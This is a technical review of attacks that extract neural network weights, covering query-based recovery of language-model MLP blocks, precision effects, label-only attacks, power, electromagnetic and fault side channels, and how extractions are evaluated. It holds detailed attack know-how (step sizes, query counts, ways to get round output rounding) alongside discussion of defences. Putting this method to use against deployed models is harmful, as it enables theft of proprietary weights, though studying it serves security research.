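Gemma-3-1B was the only target for which the recovery covered every input and output of a block. Its activation is GELU instead of SiLU. GELU also satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so the orientation step works unchanged, but the fit for gate length needs a different formula. The median output error was 0.49%, and the worst was 5.6%. Among entries at least 5% as large as the largest in their row, 59% to 63% matched exactly and 89% to 91% were within one ULP, depending on the matrix.

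### Why do the weights match less well than the outputs?

Shi and Fu do not explain where the missed entries come from, so the explanation here is inference. A simple model assumes that the stored weights are Gaussian and that each gate row, value row and output column has random, independent errors of the same relative size. The errors of the three vectors then combine to give an output error about √3 times as large as the error in each vector. Working backwards from the measured output error gives the expected match rates, which help to show which results are surprising.

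| Target | Median output error | Exact: expected | Exact: measured | Within one ULP: expected | Within one ULP: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.097% | 87% | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-1B, larger entries only | 0.49% | 56% | 59–63% | 88% | 89–91% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 0.000004% to 0.0009% | over 99.8% | no figure | over 99.9% | 84–97% |

The Llama and Gemma results are close to what the model predicts. An output error of 0.1% implies weight errors that are too large to recover many of the smaller BF16 entries exactly. The half-gap rule alone seems enough to explain these misses.

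Qwen's output errors are between 110 and 25,000 times smaller than Llama's, but its share of entries within one ULP is similar or lower. Near-zero weights alone can't explain this, because in a layer with an output error of about 10⁻⁷, between 3% and 16% of the weights would have to be smaller than a hundred-thousandth of the typical weight.

Most of the remaining errors must therefore have very little effect on the outputs. The affected units may contribute almost nothing to the 128 test outputs, but they would have to be very weak. If one unit of average strength caused the entire output error of 10⁻⁷, its contribution would be wrong by only about 0.0006%, whereas one BF16 ULP is 0.4% to 0.8% of a weight.

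Errors in different weights may also cancel. If two units have the same gate row, for example, an error in one coupling can offset an error in the other. Forward polish could produce such combinations, because it adjusts many weights together to fit only their outputs. Near-duplicate gates are probably not the main cause in Qwen, though. Shi and Fu found that most units' gate directions had a cosine of at most 0.45 with every other unit's.

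A wrong scale shared between a value row and its output column can't fully explain the misses, because the gate rows have no free scale and their match rates fall in the same range. Breaking down the misses by unit would help distinguish weak units from cancellation as causes, since weak units would concentrate errors in particular rows, while cancellation could spread them across many rows.

If errors in the recovered weights cancel, rounding can make the copy behave worse. Rounding would return many weights to their stored values but leave others wrong, and the remaining errors would no longer be offset. The rounded copy would then have a larger output error even though more of its weights were exact. The Qwen output errors are for the recovered weights before rounding, and the match rates are for the weights after rounding.

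### From an isolated block to a complete model

The attacks on ReLU networks query complete networks, but these networks are small. The largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted has about 100,000 weights, while a single Qwen3-0.6B block has 9.4 million.

Shi and Fu choose the block's input vector and read its full output vector. Someone using a language model through its public interface can do neither, because earlier layers turn the user's text into the block's input and later layers transform the block's output before the user sees anything. Shi and Fu do not show how to work around either obstacle, and they describe doing so as the main open step towards attacking a complete model.

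They also gave the attack the block's correct dimensions and activation function. They ran each target only once, so they can't report a success rate. They chose several settings separately for each model. They tested the copies on random Gaussian inputs, which may differ from the vectors that reach the block when the model processes text.

Even with direct access to a block, the number of queries could be an obstacle. Shi and Fu estimate that 9.9 to 28.5 million queries, made one after another at 10 to 100 milliseconds each, would take between 27 hours and 33 days.

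## What changes when the target computes or answers in low precision?

BF16 weights are the easiest to recover by rounding, because an estimate can be off by 0.2% to 0.4% and still round to the correct weight. But a target with BF16 weights often computes in BF16 too, which rounds its outputs by up to 0.4%. This makes the weights harder to estimate, because the attacker has to work them out from small differences between those outputs.

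### Why small steps stop working

The curvature estimate in Shi and Fu's attack adds and subtracts four outputs and divides the result by 4h², where h is the size of the input steps. Let u be the largest relative error that rounding can cause. Each output can then be wrong by up to u|f|, where |f| is the size of the output. In the worst case the four errors add up to 4u|f|, so the curvature is wrong by

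u|f| / h²

At h = 0.003, the step in the FP64 experiments, dividing by h² multiplies the rounding error by about 111,000.

| Output format | u | Worst error at h = 0.003 | Step used | Worst error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000000000012 × \|f\| | 0.003 | 0.000000000012 × \|f\| |
| FP32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0066 × \|f\| | 0.3 | 0.00000066 × \|f\| |
| FP16 | 0.00049 | 54 × \|f\| | 5 and 10 | 0.00002 × \|f\| (at h = 5) |
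| BF16 | 0.0039 | 434 × \|f\| | 5 | 0.00016 × \|f\| |

Suppose a BF16 target's four outputs are all near 1.3 and differ by less than 0.0001 before rounding. BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart at this size, so the four outputs usually round to the same number and the estimated curvature is 0, whatever the true curvature is. If one output falls on the other side of a rounding threshold, the estimate is 217 or −217, again regardless of the true curvature.

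A larger step reduces this error but introduces another, because the curvature changes between the four inputs. This second error grows in proportion to h², so the total is roughly

u|f| / h² + Kh²

where K depends on how quickly the curvature changes. The total is smallest when h is the fourth root of u|f|/K, where it equals 2√(u|f|K).

The best step is therefore proportional to the fourth root of u. If 0.3 is right for FP32 outputs, the rule gives 0.002 for FP64 and 4.8 for BF16, close to the 0.003 and 5 that Shi and Fu used. For FP16 it gives about 2.9, but they combined measurements at h = 5 and h = 10 by Richardson extrapolation. Doubling the step quadruples the Kh² error, so multiplying the h = 5 estimate by 4, subtracting the h = 10 estimate and dividing by 3 cancels it. This allows larger steps but requires more queries.

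A step of 5 is small relative to the whole input. In the FP64 experiments, each of the 192 input coordinates had a typical size of about 4, so the whole input had a length of about 56. Moving two coordinates by 5 each shifts it by about 7. If the gate weight on a coordinate is 0.02, a step of 5 changes the gate's input by only 0.1, and SiLU is nearly linear over that distance.

Even at the best step, the error in the curvature measurement shrinks only with the square root of u, while the tolerance for rounding a weight shrinks with u. Changing both the storage and the outputs from BF16 to FP32 therefore makes the measurement up to 256 times more accurate, but the recovered weights have to be 65,536 times more accurate. By this measure, an all-FP32 target is harder to recover exactly than an all-BF16 one, although its outputs contain much more detail. The easiest target has BF16 weights and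 computes in FP64, the combination in the previous section.

### Slopes and paired inputs

ReLU networks are less sensitive to rounding because attacks on them measure slopes. A slope needs only two outputs, and its worst rounding error is u|f|/h instead of u|f|/h². The function is also linear between folds, so a larger h causes no approximation error until the step reaches another fold. With BF16 outputs, the worst rounding error is 1.3|f| at h = 0.003 but only 0.004|f| at h = 1. In a large network, though, the folds may be too close together for a step of 1.

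The GLU attack also compares outputs at x and −x, without dividing by h². Rounding can still cause large relative errors when the inputs are small. For one SiLU unit whose gate input is z, half the difference between the two outputs is tanh(z/2) times half their sum. At z = 0.04, a typical value for the attack's small inputs if the gate row has length 1, half the difference is 2% of half the sum. A BF16 rounding error of 0.4% of the output can therefore be 20% of half the difference, which is the quantity the attacker wants.

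### Rounding only the answers

To isolate the effect of output precision, Shi and Fu ran the first block of Qwen3-0.6B in FP64 and rounded only the output vector. They attacked 192 input coordinates and 128 outputs, then compared each copy with the unrounded block on 4,096 test inputs.

| Returned format | Gate directions found, out of 3,072 | Median output error | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
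| FP32 | 3,071 | 0.8% | 16% |
| FP16 | 3,072 | 1.9% | 20% |
| BF16, relaxed acceptance | 2,975 | 8.0% | 23% |

With FP64 outputs, an extraction of the same block and dimensions had a median error of 0.08%.

In the BF16 row, "relaxed" refers to the test for whether a candidate gate direction fits the curvature data. Shi and Fu raised its threshold from 0.02 to 0.20 and then searched the leftover data three more times, but still missed 97 directions. They conclude that the test does not support recovery from BF16 outputs under the normal threshold. Exact recovery is impossible here because rounding cannot supply a missing unit.

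The missing units may explain much of the output error. If all 3,072 units contributed equally and independently, leaving out one would cause a typical error of √(1/3,072), or 1.8%, and leaving out 97 would cause 18%. These figures are a little over twice the measured medians for FP32 and BF16, respectively, so the missing units could account for all of the error even if they contribute less than average. In FP16, the attack found the full number of candidates, so missing units could explain the error only if some candidates don't match a real gate row. This is possible because the count only shows that the candidates differ from one another.

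The biggest improvement came from fitting gate lengths and couplings to paired outputs at several input sizes. This reduced the attack's residual, a measure of how badly the copy fits the curvature data, from 0.47 to 0.026 for FP32 outputs and from 0.61 to 0.036 for FP16. For BF16, the residual fell only from 0.48 to 0.14.

### Low precision throughout

A target that computes in BF16 also rounds the numbers inside the block. The BF16 Qwen run used vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM took BF16 inputs and rounded the gate and value projections, their product and the output.

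Small steps are then useless even before the output is rounded. BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart, so adding 0.003 to an input coordinate of 5 gives 5 again, and the four queries would be identical. Rounding inside the block has a similar effect. With a weight of 0.02, a step of 0.003 changes a gate's input by 0.00006, which will rarely change its rounded value if that value is between 1 and 2, where the gap is 0.0078. A step of 5 changes the input by 0.1, or about 13 gaps.

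Shi and Fu attacked four blocks that ran in finite precision, each on 192 input coordinates. Kshana-170M and AMD-Llama-135M are small language models, and T5-v1.1-small is a text-to-text model from Google.

| Target | Storage / arithmetic | Hidden units | Outputs | Median error | 90th-percentile error | Lowest gate cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | BF16 / BF16 | 3,072 | 512 | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.05 |
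| Kshana-170M | FP16 / FP16 | 1,536 | 576 | 0.87% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| AMD-Llama-135M | FP32 / TF32 | 2,048 | 768 | 0.87% | 2.0% | 0.26 |
| T5-v1.1-small | FP32 / FP32 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.31% | 0.46% | 0.998 |

None of the four recoveries is storage-exact. The median cosine is above 0.9999 in all four, but in three of them at least one recovered gate row points in almost the wrong direction. A final adjustment of the value and output weights lowered the median errors by 0.4% to 3.8%, but it held the gate rows fixed and so could not repair them.

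The T5 copy has the smallest output error but is probably the furthest from exact recovery. Its output error of 0.31% is at least 50,000 times the relative tolerance for recovering an FP32 weight exactly, while the Qwen copy's 4.6% error is 12 to 24 times the tolerance for a BF16 weight.

For Qwen, 2.19% of the 2,752,512 recovered weights matched exactly, 6.38% were within one ULP and 10.33% were within two. The median gate cosine of 0.9999 is compatible with so few matches. Its unrounded value is 0.999946, which is an angle of about 0.6 degrees, or an error of about 1% of the row's length. Even without any error in the length, that is several times what BF16 rounding can correct.

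The value rows and output columns make up 79% of these weights. They also have a free scale, which we cannot determine from the storage grid when the errors are several BF16 gaps wide. If the search picked a scale at random, only about 0.8% of these entries would match.

The match rates also suggest that many of the exact matches are luck. If the errors are much larger than the gap between adjacent representable numbers, an estimate is about equally likely to round to any of several neighbouring numbers. One of those numbers matches the true value exactly, three are within one ULP of it and five are within two, so the match rates should be in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. The measured ratio is 1 : 2.9 : 4.7.

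These four runs don't show how much of the error comes from precision. The models differ in width, activation function and number of outputs, and Shi and Fu ran each target once. They also tuned the inputs to the target. For T5 they used input coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a step of 0.0375, an eighth of the step they used for Qwen with FP32 outputs.

Comparing the two BF16 experiments on the same Qwen block can be misleading because they differ in more than rounding. The median error was 8.0% with only the outputs rounded and 4.6% with everything rounded, but the extra rounding is unlikely to have reduced the error. The second experiment also used 512 outputs instead of 128, so each query returned four times as many numbers. Kshana and AMD-Llama have almost the same median error, and their matrix multiplications both take inputs with 10 fraction bits, but the similar errors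 could be a coincidence. Isolating the effect of precision would require testing one block with fixed settings and several random seeds, changing only one format at a time.

### Attacks that see only labels

A class label is the coarsest rounding of an output, since it shows only which score is highest. Attackers can still get precise measurements from labels by making small adjustments to the inputs.

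Suppose a target labels one image "dog" and another "cat". The attacker queries the image halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Each query returns only a label, but 40 queries locate the change to within a trillionth of the original distance. Where the label changes, the scores for "dog" and "cat" are equal, which gives an equation for the target's weights. The equation's accuracy depends on how precisely the attacker can choose the input and how precisely the target computes.

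All such points together form the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary is flat except where it crosses a fold, so its bends show where the folds are, which gives the weights of the hidden units up to scale.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents the first hard-label attack that aims for functional equivalence, which works on networks with a single output. On an untrained 2048-4-1 network, tightening the search precision for boundary points from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ reduced the largest weight error by a factor of about 160, from 0.0007 to 0.0000045, while the number of queries rose only from 10.5 million to 12 million. Even the less accurate copy gave the same label as the target on 99.98% of a million random inputs.

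The obstacle was computing time, which according to Chen and colleagues grows roughly as n·2^(n²+n+k) for n hidden units in k layers. A single layer of 16 units would take about 2²⁷⁷ steps. Their test networks had at most four hidden units.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, removed the exponential growth and reported extracting a network with 935,370 parameters trained on CIFAR-10. However, its experiments on trained networks used information an attacker doesn't have, according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026). They calculated the directions of the decision boundary from the target's weights and read its internal states to detect when units switched on or off. A later version of the first paper added a demonstration that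 used only labels, but on a specially constructed network with three hidden layers of 32 units.

The September 2026 attack targeted trained networks and used only their output labels. The networks had 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and 10 classes. One pair was trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and the other on images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Label agreement |
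|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The agreement figures come from 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, not from images. The attack recovered every hidden unit except those active on at most 1% of such inputs.

The main advance was a more efficient way to find a fold's sign, meaning which side of it is active. The method compares the directions of the decision boundary on the two sides of each bend, using bends the attacker has already collected. In a separate test on an MNIST network with five layers of 128 units, given exact information about the bends, it found 506 of 510 signs correctly, compared with 337 for the earlier method on the same bends.

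When each recovered row of hidden-layer weights was scaled to length 1, the largest error in any row was 0.0000093. A typical entry in a row of 784 weights is then about 0.036, and an error of up to 0.00012 in an entry that size still rounds to the correct BF16 value. If the target had stored its weights in BF16 but computed in high precision, the recovered rows would have been accurate enough to find the scales and recover most hidden-layer entries exactly. The attack did not attempt that step. In this respect, an attacker who sees only labels from a high-precision target can do better than one who sees whole vectors from a BF16 target.

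The final layer would be harder to recover exactly, because labels leave more of it undetermined than numerical outputs do. Adding the same number to all ten weights from one hidden unit changes every score by the same amount, so no label changes. The same is true of adding one number to all ten biases, so a layer with 16 hidden units has 17 numbers that labels can't determine. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor also changes no label, which makes that factor the eighteenth.

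All three label-only attacks assume that the target computes in high precision. In BF16, representable scores near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so two classes can have equal rounded scores across a band of inputs, where the label depends on how the software breaks ties. If the inputs must also be BF16 numbers, the search has to stop at two neighbouring values, which differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Carlini and colleagues point out that using more floating-point bits shrinks rounding errors exponentially for a modest increase in computing time, but an attacker can do this only in their own calculations.

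### Does rounding the outputs protect a model?

Chen and colleagues note that the earlier attacks on ReLU networks all relied on numerical outputs, and that the researchers behind them described returning only labels as a defence. It now protects small ReLU networks mainly by increasing the number of queries an attack needs. In the September 2026 experiments, the attack needed almost 400,000 queries per parameter on four-layer networks with about 13,500 parameters. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed about 30 per weight for the 784-128-1 network, which returned FP64 numbers. That network was also shallower, which accounts for some of the difference.

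Shi and Fu suggest a milder measure, returning rounded numbers, for services that expose something like a GLU block. They also suggest restricting access, limiting query rates and looking for suspicious pairs of inputs. They did not test these as defences, and they note that rounded outputs still allowed functional recovery in their experiments.

How much less precise outputs hurt users depends on how they use them. Labels are enough for a user who wants only the top answer, but one who ranks thousands of items by score may lose the order of close ones, since BF16 rounds both 0.9412 and 0.9418 to 0.94140625.

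If the target rounds only at the end, an attacker may be able to get around the rounding with the method used for labels. A BF16 output changes from 1 to 1.0078 when the unrounded output passes the midpoint, 1.0039. Searching for the input at which this happens would give an equation as precise as the input and the computation allow. Rounding probably protects less than returning only labels, because a rounded output has many such thresholds, while a label changes only at a decision boundary. Shi and Fu did not try this in their output-rounding test.

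Computing in BF16 and accepting only BF16 inputs limits this search by restricting the inputs and adding rounding errors inside the network. It adds no overhead if the service already runs that way. An attacker can still average measurements over many different inputs, although repeating one query would normally repeat the same rounding error. If the errors were independent, reducing them tenfold would take 100 times as many queries. For the Qwen run in BF16, that would be about a billion queries, or nearly four months at 10 milliseconds each. Low precision would therefore be a more effective defence if the service also limited the number of queries. Neither measure would prevent an attacker from building an approximate copy, such as the one with a 4.6% median error.

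### Fixed-point targets

Privacy-preserving inference lets someone use a model without revealing their input to the model's owner. Many of these systems represent each real number as an integer times a fixed fraction, because the underlying cryptography computes on integers. For example, a 16-bit format with 8 fraction bits stores multiples of 1/256 from −128 to just under 128.

With this even spacing of 1/256, an attacker must estimate every weight, large or small, with an error below 1/512. Inputs are also multiples of 1/256, or about 0.0039, so the attacker couldn't change an input by 0.003.

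Fixed-point arithmetic can also make recovery easier, because numbers that overflow its range may wrap around and cause the jumps that Zhang and colleagues exploit. In this example, 128 becomes −128, a jump of 256. That is 65,536 times the gap between neighbouring numbers, so rounding can't easily hide it.

These jumps may also reveal the scale of a ReLU unit's weights and bias, which normally can't be determined. The unit's fold occurs where its input is 0, and doubling the weights and bias does not move that point. An overflow occurs where the unit's input reaches 128. After doubling, it would occur where the original input was 64, so the original and rescaled networks would no longer behave identically on inputs that cause an overflow.

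The owner could use wider integers, so that only enormous inputs cause an overflow, or reject inputs outside a permitted range. Rejecting inputs is awkward in a system that hides them from the owner, because the range check would also have to run without revealing them.

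## Can physical measurements recover the stored bits?

Someone who holds the device that runs a network can measure the chip's power draw and electromagnetic field as well as the network's outputs. The power draw and field vary with the numbers the chip handles at each step, and those numbers may differ between two networks that always give the same outputs.

In the two-unit ReLU network with interchangeable sets of weights, unit 1 has incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 in set A, and 8, −4 and 0.75 in set C. For an input of 0.75, the unit adds 1.5 to the output in both sets. But multiplying the input by the incoming weight gives 1.5 in set A and 6 in set C. In FP32, the bit pattern of 1.5 contains eight 1s and that of 6 contains three. The proof that queries cannot distinguish the two sets assumes that an attacker observes only outputs, so it does not cover a measurement that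 depends on the number of 1s.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes two common models of what such measurements pick up. One is the number of 1s in a value (its Hamming weight), which usually matters when the value travels along a data bus. The other is the number of bits that change when one value overwrites another (the Hamming distance). Under either model, an attacker who knows the inputs can predict the signal for each candidate weight and keep the candidate whose prediction best fits the recordings, called traces. The timing of a signal within a trace also shows which multiplication produced it, and this reveals the order of the units.

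### A deliberate fault

Early physical attacks produced close copies. In *SNIFF*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) list a 2019 electromagnetic attack that recovered full networks with an average weight error of 0.0025. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 20 times the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Their own goal is exact extraction, and they point out that the impossibility result covers only queries to a device working normally.

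Their method uses faults, which are deliberate disturbances, for instance from a laser, that change a value during the computation. In the last layer of a classifier, a weight w multiplies an input I, and the product is one term in the score of a class. Flipping the product's sign bit changes the score by 2Iw. If the class has probability z without the fault and z̃ with it, then

w = (1/2I) · ln[ (1/z̃ − 1) / (1/z − 1) ]

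For example, if I = 1 and the fault lowers the probability from 0.6225 to 0.3775, w is about 0.5.

Ordinary queries cannot determine this weight, because adding the same amount to every weight from one hidden unit changes neither the probabilities nor the labels. The fault breaks this symmetry because its effect depends on the size of the one weight it hits.

The formula requires I, so Breier and colleagues target networks whose earlier layers come unchanged from a public model and whose last layer alone is secret. Recovering each weight requires a separate fault. ResNet-50, a public image model, passes 2,048 features to the last layer, so a ten-class network built on it requires 20,480 faults.

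The recovery experiments ran in Keras, a software library, with FP64 numbers. The error was at most 10⁻¹³, which Breier and colleagues attribute to the precision of the software. The formula is exact in real-number arithmetic, but the recovered numbers may not be exact. For an FP64 weight of 0.02, an error of 10⁻¹³ is about 29,000 times the gap between adjacent FP64 values. With FP32 weights and equally precise probabilities, rounding to the nearest FP32 value would have recovered every weight larger than about 0.000002.

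### One FP32 weight, bit for bit

Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered all 32 bits of a weight from power measurements on a small microcontroller running a 67-weight network. They targeted the first weight of the first layer, which they had set to 1.43 and the device stored as about 1.42999995. The attacker chose the input that this weight multiplied.

Before the attack, they recorded 50,000 traces while the same board ran 500 networks with random, known weights. They used these traces to learn how the power draw changes with the number of 1s in the product. A single trace gave little information because the noise was two to three times as large as the effect of one extra 1.

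The attack used 1,000 traces. It first compared 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2, using only the leading bits of the product, and then refined the best ones. The resulting estimate, 1.4299961, was 33 ULP below the stored weight, too far for rounding to correct. Fillo and colleagues then used the traces again to test every FP32 number within 512 ULP of the estimate against all 32 bits of the product, and the stored weight fitted best.

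The lowest bits were easier to recover than the others. After only seven traces, the stored weight scored higher than all 1,024 of its nearest neighbours.

### Look-alike weights

The hardest candidates to rule out were far from the true weight, w. The first stage kept six candidates: 1.4299, 0.7150, 0.3575, 0.1787, 0.0894 and −1.4300. These are approximately w, w/2, w/4, w/8, w/16 and −w. They were hard to tell apart because halving the weight changes only the product's exponent, and reversing its sign changes only the sign bit.

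Here are the products for an input of 0.5.

| Candidate | Product | Sign bit and exponent bits | 1s in these bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.715 | 0 01111110 | 6 |
| w/2 | 0.3575 | 0 01111101 | 6 |
| w/4 | 0.17875 | 0 01111100 | 5 |
| −w | −0.715 | 1 01111110 | 7 |

Since the fraction bits are the same in all four rows, w and w/2 have the same number of 1s. For an input of 0.9, the count for w is one higher than for w/2, so a range of inputs can separate them. With the traces taken in the order they were recorded, the attack kept returning w/256 until it had 446 traces.

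This is the same power of two that the storage grid and the timing measurements on microcontrollers did not determine. Power measurements can determine it, although this takes more evidence than recovering the fraction bits.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes how the sign can be harder to recover in layers whose inputs are never negative, such as those directly after a ReLU. The first product in a sum then has the same sign for every non-zero input, so switching from w to −w changes the count by the same amount each time, and a correlation attack ignores constant differences. In one simulated network, the attack therefore recovered last-layer weights with the wrong sign, and the recovered model consistently misclassified the affected class. A few labelled images were enough to find and correct the error.

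### When neighbouring weights give the same number

A device rounds each product before using it, so two neighbouring weights can give the same rounded result. In a format with three fraction bits, for example, numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, so the weights 1.75 and 1.875 are neighbours. Numbers are 0.25 apart between 2 and 4, and 1 apart between 8 and 16.

| Calculation | Weight 1.75 | Weight 1.875 |
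|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.25 | 2.1875, rounds to 2.25 | 2.34375, rounds to 2.25 |
| Multiply by 1.75 | 3.0625, rounds to 3 | 3.28125, rounds to 3.25 |
| Add the second product to 8 | 11, stays 11 | 11.25, rounds to 11 |

With an input of 1.25, the candidate weights give the same product, which is called a collision, so even a perfect measurement of the product could not reveal which weight the device used. With an input of 1.75, the measurement could reveal the weight, unless it captured only the total after the addition, where the values also collide.

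*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* measures how often this happens in a trained image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, all in FP16. When each weight was compared with whichever neighbour collided with it more often, the two products were identical for about 25% of inputs. A network adds the products one at a time to a running total. The totals were identical for about 50% of inputs for the second weight in a sum, and this approached 100% for the last weights in long sums. The running total tends to grow, which widens the gaps between representable totals, so a small change in one product is lost to rounding.

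If two weights collide on one input, that trace can't distinguish them, but a trace from a different input may. If 99% of inputs collide, 10,000 traces include about 100 useful ones. If 99.99% collide, the same number of traces includes one useful trace on average, with a 37% chance of none. Totals that differ can also contain the same number of 1s, in which case a measurement that reveals only that number can't distinguish them.

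To find out how many traces exact recovery takes, the study simulated noise-free measurements of the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running total. Under the same conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover the full key of AES, a standard cipher. For the image classifier, 150,000 traces recovered the first layer exactly but left errors in several deeper layers.

Deeper layers pose another problem because their inputs vary less. In VGG-11, a larger image classifier, some inputs to a late layer were zero in every trace. The weights on those inputs never changed a running total, so the attack could not recover them. Those weights also had no effect on the network's outputs for the traced images.

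### From one weight to a whole network

The weight that Fillo and colleagues recovered avoids most of these difficulties. It is used in the computation's first multiplication, so the product is not added to an earlier total. The attacker controls the input directly, and the network's other weights do not affect the product. In a deeper layer, the attacker must calculate the inputs from weights already recovered. Even in the simulation, the first layer was the easiest.

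Fillo and colleagues' result shows that real, noisy measurements can contain enough information to determine every bit of an FP32 weight, including the scale that queries cannot determine. It is weaker evidence about how often the attack would work. In 100 repetitions for each number of traces, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. But all the repetitions drew on the same 5,000 traces of the same weight, so these figures show how many traces that weight needs, not the success rate across weights. If each of the network's 67 weights independently had a 99% chance of being recovered, the chance of recovering all of them would be about 51%. They also used the same board for learning and attack, and they leave other devices and deeper layers to future work.

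On larger hardware, Horvath and colleagues measured electromagnetic signals from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which run neural networks on small GPUs. For FP16 weights, collecting the traces took ten days and aligning them took another one or two. Each weight then took about six minutes, so 550,000 weights would take more than six years on one machine, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

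The most realistic test in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* uses a noise level based on the physical experiments in *BarraCUDA*. To set that level, the study simulated a network with random weights, as in those experiments, and gave the attack the correct values of all preceding weights. It then adjusted the noise until the results were consistent with the physical ones. The realistic test kept this noise level and the 12.24 million traces but used a trained network and natural images, and the attack had to rely on its own estimates of the preceding weights.

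| Simulated target | Preceding weights | First layer exact | Second layer exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, random weights | Correct values supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained | The attack's own estimates | 33.9% | 1.74% |

In the trained network, that is 293 of 864 weights in the first layer and 5 of 288 in the second. If the experimenter supplies the earlier weights, high match rates for individual weights can therefore be weak evidence that a full extraction would succeed.

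Correcting earlier mistakes would be difficult because small ones are hard to detect. When the researchers changed one weight by 1 ULP in a middle layer, the running total returned to its original value within a few additions for more than 80% of inputs. A wrong sign is easier to detect. If all the weights feeding one unit have the wrong sign, predictions for the next layer fit the traces much worse, and the researchers used this to correct signs in VGG-11.

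The same rounding makes an approximate copy much easier to obtain than an exact one. Without noise, 5,000 traces of Hamming distances, or 20,000 of Hamming weights, were enough to copy the eight-layer network and match its test accuracy of about 84%. VGG-11, with 9.7 million weights, also took about 20,000 traces. For the 21-layer ResNet-18, even 200,000 were not enough, and that run would have cost more than $5,000 in computing time. This number grew roughly exponentially with depth but seemed to depend little on the number of weights. Even modest noise raised the number of traces needed by about two orders of magnitude.

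The researchers conclude that better equipment and more traces are unlikely to be enough for full recovery, which will take new techniques. Their simulations do not rule out such techniques, because the simulated attack uses only one measured value per weight, the running total. If a device also exposed each product before adding it, only the collisions from multiplication would remain. An attack could also combine measurements from several moments in each trace, as Fillo and colleagues did with five.

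*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* suggests, but does not test, that integer networks may be easier targets. Integer sums do not round, so two different weights give different totals for every non-zero input, as long as the total stays in range. Horvath and colleagues report extracting 8-bit integer weights from the newer of their two boards, where collecting and aligning the traces took two days instead of eleven or twelve.

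## How should the gap between behaviour and stored weights be measured and reported?

A copy can match a classifier's accuracy even if many of its weights are wrong, as the simulated physical attacks showed. A copy with 99% of the stored weights correct can also behave badly if the other 1% make up whole hidden units. Anyone evaluating an extraction therefore needs to measure outputs and weights separately.

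Shi and Fu call the two results functional recovery and storage recovery. They compare weights only after recovery is finished, so the target's file cannot influence the copy.

### Measuring the outputs

Each test input gives one relative output error, the size of the difference between the two outputs divided by the size of the target's output. A single summary statistic can hide how much these errors vary. For the Gemma block, Shi and Fu report a median of 0.49%, a 99th percentile of 1.8% and a maximum of 5.6%, about 11 times the median. Relative error is undefined when the target's output is zero, as it often is for a small ReLU network, so absolute error is the better choice there.

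The largest error found depends on how many inputs the experimenter tried. If N random inputs all have errors of at most ε, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/N of all inputs from the same distribution exceed ε. Shi and Fu's final evaluations of their finite-precision runs used 4,096 inputs, enough to limit larger errors to about one input in 1,400. Carlini and colleagues drew a billion inputs, took the largest error as ε and reported it with δ = 10⁻⁹. But if one input in a billion had a larger error, a sample of that size would miss all such inputs 37% of the time. Three billion inputs would give 95% confidence in that δ.

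The test inputs should also be new. Shi and Fu used one set of 4,096 queries to choose between candidate copies and a separate set to evaluate the one they chose. Reusing the first set would have favoured whichever candidate happened to do well on it.

For the high-precision Qwen copies, they also compared curvature along random directions. The relative error in curvature was three to seven times the median output error. This second test is useful because two functions can have nearly equal values while their slopes change differently.

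Even a stated input distribution can be ambiguous. In Carlini and colleagues' introduction, every input coordinate is between 0 and 1, but in their results section, the inputs are points in the network's input space with length less than d₀, the number of input coordinates. These descriptions agree if the input space is the unit cube, but elsewhere in the paper it is all real vectors. For a network with 784 inputs, a random point in the cube has a length of about 16, while nearly all points in the ball of radius 784 have lengths close to 784.

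Label agreement needs a baseline, because separately trained networks already agree on easy inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained 90 copies of a Fashion-MNIST classifier and ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class. Under the two best rankings, nearly all 90 copies gave the same label as the target on roughly the most typical half of the images. High agreement on those images is therefore weak evidence that an attack recovered anything specific to the target. Scoring an independently trained network on the same images would show how much agreement to expect without an attack.

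### Worst-case bounds

Checking equivalence on every possible input, rather than on a sample, is NP-hard. Jagielski and colleagues prove this by turning subset sum, the hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, into a question about equivalence.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 7, 12 and 20 and the total is 22. Take a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and let s = 3x₁ + 7x₂ + 12x₃ + 20x₄. The network computes

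max(0, s − 21.5) + max(0, s − 22.5) − 2·max(0, s − 22)

For whole numbers s, this is 0.5 when s = 22 and zero otherwise. The network therefore differs from one that always returns zero only if some subset adds up to 22. Here 3 + 7 + 12 = 22, so their outputs differ on the input (1, 1, 1, 0). If the required total were 21, no subset would add up to it and the networks would be equivalent.

A fast equivalence test that worked for all networks would solve every subset-sum puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method for that. A puzzle with 100 numbers gives about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Having both sets of weights doesn't help, since the weights are the numbers in the puzzle.

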